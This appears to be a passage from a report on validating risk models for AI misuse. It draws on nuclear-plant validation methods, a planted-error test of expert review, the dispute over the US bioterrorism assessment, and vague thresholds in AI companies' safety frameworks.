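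A fire detector for nuclear plants shows how a test can share a model's assumptions. In *Evaluation of Automation Trustworthiness in Nuclear Power Plants*, Khalid, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained an AI system to recognise fires in camera images, using 10,000 virtual-reality images of simulated fires. The simulation that produced the images also labelled each one "fire" or "no fire". The detector reached about 98.5% accuracy in validation.

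The 98.5% shows that the detector recognises fires as the simulation depicts them. If real smoke looks different, the detector could pass this test and still fail in a plant. Khalid and colleagues say that data from real experiments are always preferable, but that suitable images of the fires they wanted to study can be hard to find.

### What one reviewer can prove

Some inputs come only from judgement, so review by another expert may be the best available check. In a SaferAI test, the reviewer objected to all three false values planted among twelve probabilities for a ransomware attack on a small company.

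| Step | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high too |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The result is encouraging, especially for the third error, where the reviewer explained why the planted reason was wrong. Audit logs can stop an attacker only if someone reads them, and criminals often need just part of the data.

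But catching three planted errors out of three doesn't establish a high detection rate. A reviewer who notices 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers notice at least 90% of planted errors, the team would need 29 independent catches without a miss.

Murray and colleagues had also warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, which gave him a reason to look harder than usual. They published his comments on the three planted values but not on the other nine, so readers can't tell how often he objected to an original estimate. A reviewer who objected to nine of the twelve values at random would catch all three planted errors 38% of the time.

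The planted errors were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points, and the reviewer objected only mildly to two of them. A reviewer might miss an error of five points at every step, which could still change the overall estimate a lot. If ten steps each have a true success rate of 70% and the model uses 75%, it estimates a 5.6% chance of completing all ten, double the true chance of 2.8%.

The test also measured the reviewer against the team's own estimates. His beliefs were closer to those estimates than to the planted values, but the estimates could still be wrong, and the team had marked its source material for all three as weak. The test covered only the baseline, so it did not check the estimates of how much AI helps.

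The test does show why reviewers should check individual steps. Two planted errors raised the estimated chance of a successful attack and one lowered it. Multiplied together, they would have reduced the estimate by only 39%. Someone who checked the total against rough crime figures might have accepted it even though three inputs were badly wrong.

A larger version could use several reviewers and smaller planted errors, and also count objections to the original values. It could then estimate how many genuine errors remain. If reviewers find six of eight planted errors and nine genuine ones, their detection rate is about 75%, which suggests about twelve genuine errors in total, three of them undiscovered. The calculation assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which won't be true of a mistake the whole field shares.

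### Probabilistic validation

Nuclear engineers also have to rely on models of events for which they have little data. In *Probabilistic Validation*, Bui, Sakurahara and Reihani (2023) propose a validation method for such cases and say it also applies outside the nuclear industry. Analysts using the method judge a prediction by how uncertain it is and whether that uncertainty is acceptable for the decision.

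In the procedure Khalid and colleagues describe, the analyst lists every source of uncertainty in the inputs, the model's structure and the numerical approximations. The analyst then describes the size of each and calculates their combined effect on a quantity that already has a set limit. In a nuclear plant, this could be the temperature of a cable or the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core.

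The analyst first measures the *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The smaller it is, the more confidence the prediction deserves. The analyst then adds the *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance, and decides whether the total is acceptable. More research can reduce only the epistemic part, because chance would remain even if the analyst knew every probability exactly.

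An invented example shows how this could work for AI misuse. For simplicity, it covers only uncertainty about the average yearly harm, which has a middle estimate of $10 million.

| Risk factor | 90% range, as a factor either side of the middle | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 10 | 76% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 7% |
| Harm per success | 3 | 17% |

If the factors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range for average harm is $0.7 million to $141 million, a factor of about 14 either side of the central estimate. This is precise enough to show with 95% confidence that average harm is below a limit of $500 million, but not a limit of $100 million, so the same model can be valid for one decision and not for another.

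The last column shows where more evidence would help. Even a trial that measured the chance of success perfectly would reduce the factor only from 14 to 13, because most of the uncertainty is about the number of attempts. A trial would be far more useful if the decision depended on the risk ratio and AI changed only the chance of success. Khalid and colleagues also rank the sources of uncertainty in their method, and Murray and colleagues recommend a similar analysis to decide which risk factor to study next.

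Dependence between the factors can change whether the prediction meets the $500 million limit. If all three were high together or low together, the range would extend by a factor of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, up to $600 million, and the prediction would no longer meet it. Khalid and colleagues note that the original method did not account for dependence between uncertain inputs, and propose adding it.

Probabilistic validation has a more serious weakness for AI misuse, where many of the ranges come from experts. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which makes the total uncertainty look small and the prediction look valid. Leaving a route to harm out of the model has the same effect. The method works best when experiments inform at least some of the ranges. *Uncertainty-Based Validation Methodology and Experimental Analysis* (Albati, Sakurahara et al., 2025) combines a similar method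 with experiments to validate a simulation of how people outside a plant's control room perform during a fire.

### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

A government model of bioterrorism led to a public argument about many of these checks. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked biological threats using a probabilistic model. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices. A committee of the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, then reviewed the assessment.

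According to its published summary, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted results in the department's risk assessment, that the probability models were unnecessarily complicated, and that some models were far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour.

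DHS (2008) had already objected to a draft, which said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it, because the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". DHS denied that mathematical errors were widespread. It admitted one mistake, which it said had not affected the results.

Each part of the dispute suits a different check. Independent analysts could settle whether the model contains mathematical errors by repeating the calculations. Comparing the model with a simpler one would test the complaint that it is too detailed. DHS had made such a comparison, and reported that a simpler analysis of the same threats confirmed 75% to 80% of the main model's priorities.

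That agreement supports the assessment less than DHS suggested. If both analyses used the same expert judgements, they could share errors. It also partly supports the committee, because a simple method reproduced most of the priorities, which raises doubts about what the added complexity achieves. The remaining 20% to 25% could matter a great deal if the disagreements concerned the most serious threats.

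Nobody could settle the dispute about terrorists' behaviour by calculation. The committee argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be the output of an analysis of the attacker's aims, not an input from experts. DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered those aims.

DHS also criticised the committee's alternative, in which terrorists choose the attack that will do the most damage. It argued that even the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so a terrorist group was unlikely to know which plan would do the most damage. Such a model should therefore use the consequences the terrorists *expect*. This is a good objection, although an AI system that improved attackers' predictions would make the committee's assumption more realistic.

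Brown and Cox later continued this argument with their critics. Parnell chaired the committee, Brown sat on it, and Ezell co-wrote a technical note that DHS used in its defence.

### Opposite conclusions from similar models

Righetti notes that experts can reach vastly different conclusions even with similar models. His examples include Matthew Bunn's 2006 and John Mueller's 2009 estimates for nuclear terrorism, and the 2015 disagreement between Fouchier and Klotz over the risk of laboratory accidents.

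This can easily happen. As an invented example, suppose two analysts agree that an attack requires ten steps and that terrorists will make five attempts in a decade, but one thinks each step has an 80% chance of success and the other thinks 50%.

| | Optimist about defences | Pessimist about defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at each step | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 10.7% |
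| Chance of at least one success in five attempts | 0.5% | 43% |

For a single attempt, the estimates differ by a factor of 110. Both models would pass every test of their logic, because they are the same model with different inputs. A decade without an attack would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because such a decade is also more likely than not under the more pessimistic model.

Experiments on individual steps would narrow the gap between the analysts' estimates slowly. If the analysts accepted exact measurements of five of the ten steps, they would still disagree by a factor of about ten because of the other five. Using the same model structure can therefore help analysts locate a disagreement, but it doesn't bring their estimates closer together.

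### The accuracy a decision needs

*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020), a paper on nuclear simulations, treats judging whether a simulation is adequate as a decision that depends on the requirements and the consequences. Ranking two defences usually requires less accuracy than showing that a risk is below a fixed limit.

Suppose a model estimates expected losses of $80 million a year. Defence X halves attackers' chance of passing one necessary step, and defence Y cuts their chance of passing another by a quarter. By that estimate, X saves $40 million a year and Y saves $20 million. If the model overestimates the number of attacks by a factor of ten, the savings are really $4 million and $2 million, but X still saves twice as much as Y.

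The error does matter when deciding whether to buy either defence. If each costs $5 million a year, both are worth buying in the first case and neither is in the second. The ranking could also be wrong if X and Y worked against different kinds of attack, because the model might overestimate one kind more than the other.

Showing that a risk is below a limit gets harder as the estimate approaches the limit. Suppose a regulator tolerates an annual chance of 1%, and the model's middle estimate is 0.5%. The next table is based on a lognormal distribution for the uncertainty.

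| 90% range, as a factor either side of 0.5% | Probability that the true chance exceeds 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 5% |

A crude model may be enough when the risk is far from the limit, but even a much better one may be inadequate when the risk is close to it. For example, if the middle estimate were 0.01%, an uncertainty of a factor of ten would be no problem, because the top of the range would be only 0.1%.

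How much certainty a regulator needs depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If wrongly allowing a release would be 20 times as harmful as wrongly delaying it, a regulator who wants to minimise expected harm should delay whenever the probability of exceeding the limit is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Under this rule, the regulator would delay the release in all three cases in the table, though only narrowly when the uncertainty is a factor of two.

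In Righetti's model, the choice of estimate can determine whether the scenario reaches a harm threshold. He concludes that it would reach the "severe harm" level in OpenAI's safety framework, which he puts at $100 billion. His middle estimate is 12,000 additional deaths a year, or $105 billion at his value of $8.75 million per life, just above the threshold. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $53 billion, well below it. However, the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

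A numerical limit at least makes such a comparison possible. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent safe flight must occur less than once per billion flight hours. In contrast, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the thresholds of twelve AI companies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

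Some frameworks, such as Amazon's, refer to "material uplift" without giving a number. An increase in the chance of success from 2% to 8% would be material if the threshold were a doubling, but not if it were ten percentage points. A larger trial would measure the change more precisely but couldn't show which threshold the company meant.

The vagueness may also have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues report that a Californian law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company could make its threshold testable by specifying the baseline, the people, the outcome, the size of the change and the required confidence. For example, it could promise to add further safeguards before releasing a model unless it is 95% confident that the model raises novices' success rate at a named stand-in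 task by less than five percentage points compared with internet search.
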